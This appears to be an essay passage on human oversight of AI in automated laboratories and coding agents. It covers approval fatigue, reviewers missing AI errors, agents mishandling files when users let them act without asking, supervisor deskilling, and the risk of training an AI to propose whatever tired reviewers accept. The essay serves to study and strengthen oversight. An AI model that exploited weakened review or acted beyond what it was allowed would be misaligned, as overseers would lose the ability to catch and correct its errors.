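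That is encouraging for laboratories, where the reviewers should be experts. But reviewers can miss errors without being biased. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the AI. The AI misled them in only the other 12, and it helped them correct a wrong diagnosis in 477. The pathologists missed most of the AI's mistakes because the same cases were hard for both.

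Cardiologists did better in a trial of AMIE, a medical language model. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists supervising the model caught most of these, and that the combination made fewer errors overall. A cardiologist can check a claim about a scan against the scan report. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check.

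By that standard, some parts of an experimental proposal are much easier to review than others. A biologist can see at once that a step would overfill a tube, but checking an experiment's expected information gain would require examining the theories and forecasts used to calculate it.

### When approval becomes a formality

An AI can design more experiments than a person has time to review. GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures in its work with Ginkgo. Reviewing them all at one minute each would have taken 492 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work.

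Software developers already face this problem with AI agents that ask permission before running commands. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

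People who approve fewer actions individually may still supervise closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. A scientist might protect a laboratory better by watching for odd results than by approving every plate. This works only if the scientist can stop an experiment before it does damage.

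Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. A biologist who approves designs for years without making any may become worse at recognising a bad one. They recommend rotating reviewers, preserving their expertise through practice and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. They also warn that poor oversight can reinforce itself when developers train AI on people's feedback. For example, a laboratory that trained its experiment generator on approvals from tired reviewers would be training it to propose whatever those reviewers accept.

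A laboratory can't detect this decline from its approval records alone. If 99% of proposals are good, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. The laboratory could mix in 20 proposals it knows are faulty and block them from reaching the robots. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults would reject about 16 of them, while one who approves everything would reject none.

The reviewer's influence over the choice also depends on what the software shows them. If it presents a single proposal, the reviewer can only accept or refuse it, because the software's criterion has already eliminated the alternatives. A short list with the predicted results, risks and costs of each experiment leaves more of the decision to the reviewer. More detail can also help reviewers catch errors, although nobody can read full logs for hundreds of experiments a day. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in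 *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that flaws in AI scientist systems are easy to overlook, and Luthra and colleagues cite their finding that auditors did substantially better with full logs and code than with the finished paper alone.

Reviewers in a fast laboratory therefore use their time better by setting the permitted range of experiments, examining proposals outside it and checking a random sample of those inside. People then decide which kinds of experiment are allowed, and software chooses among them. Where experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous, a person can still choose each one.

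### The pressure to drop approval

Bengio and colleagues warn that competition can make AI developers less cautious. Laboratories racing to find the same drug or material could face a similar temptation. Based on the earlier figures, with a four-hour cycle, a campaign of 60 rounds would take 10 days without approval, 30 days with approval of every round and 12 days with a pre-approved range that covers 90% of rounds. Using the range would put a laboratory two days behind a rival that reviewed nothing, instead of 20, so its managers would have much less reason to abandon review altogether.

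They would still have a reason to keep widening the range, because each extension saves a little time and the range may not have caused any accidents so far. Extending it from 90% to 99% of rounds would save less than two days in this campaign. Dropping approval for all rounds would save about nine days over a year of 14-day assays.

Some developers let people make decisions that could be automated. NORA, an AI agent for research with geographical data, stops at several points so that people can choose the idea, dataset or method. Its developers write in *NORA* (2026) that a language model could make these choices, but they kept the stops so that people remain responsible for the research. Each stop takes users some time, but it doesn't leave laboratory robots idle.
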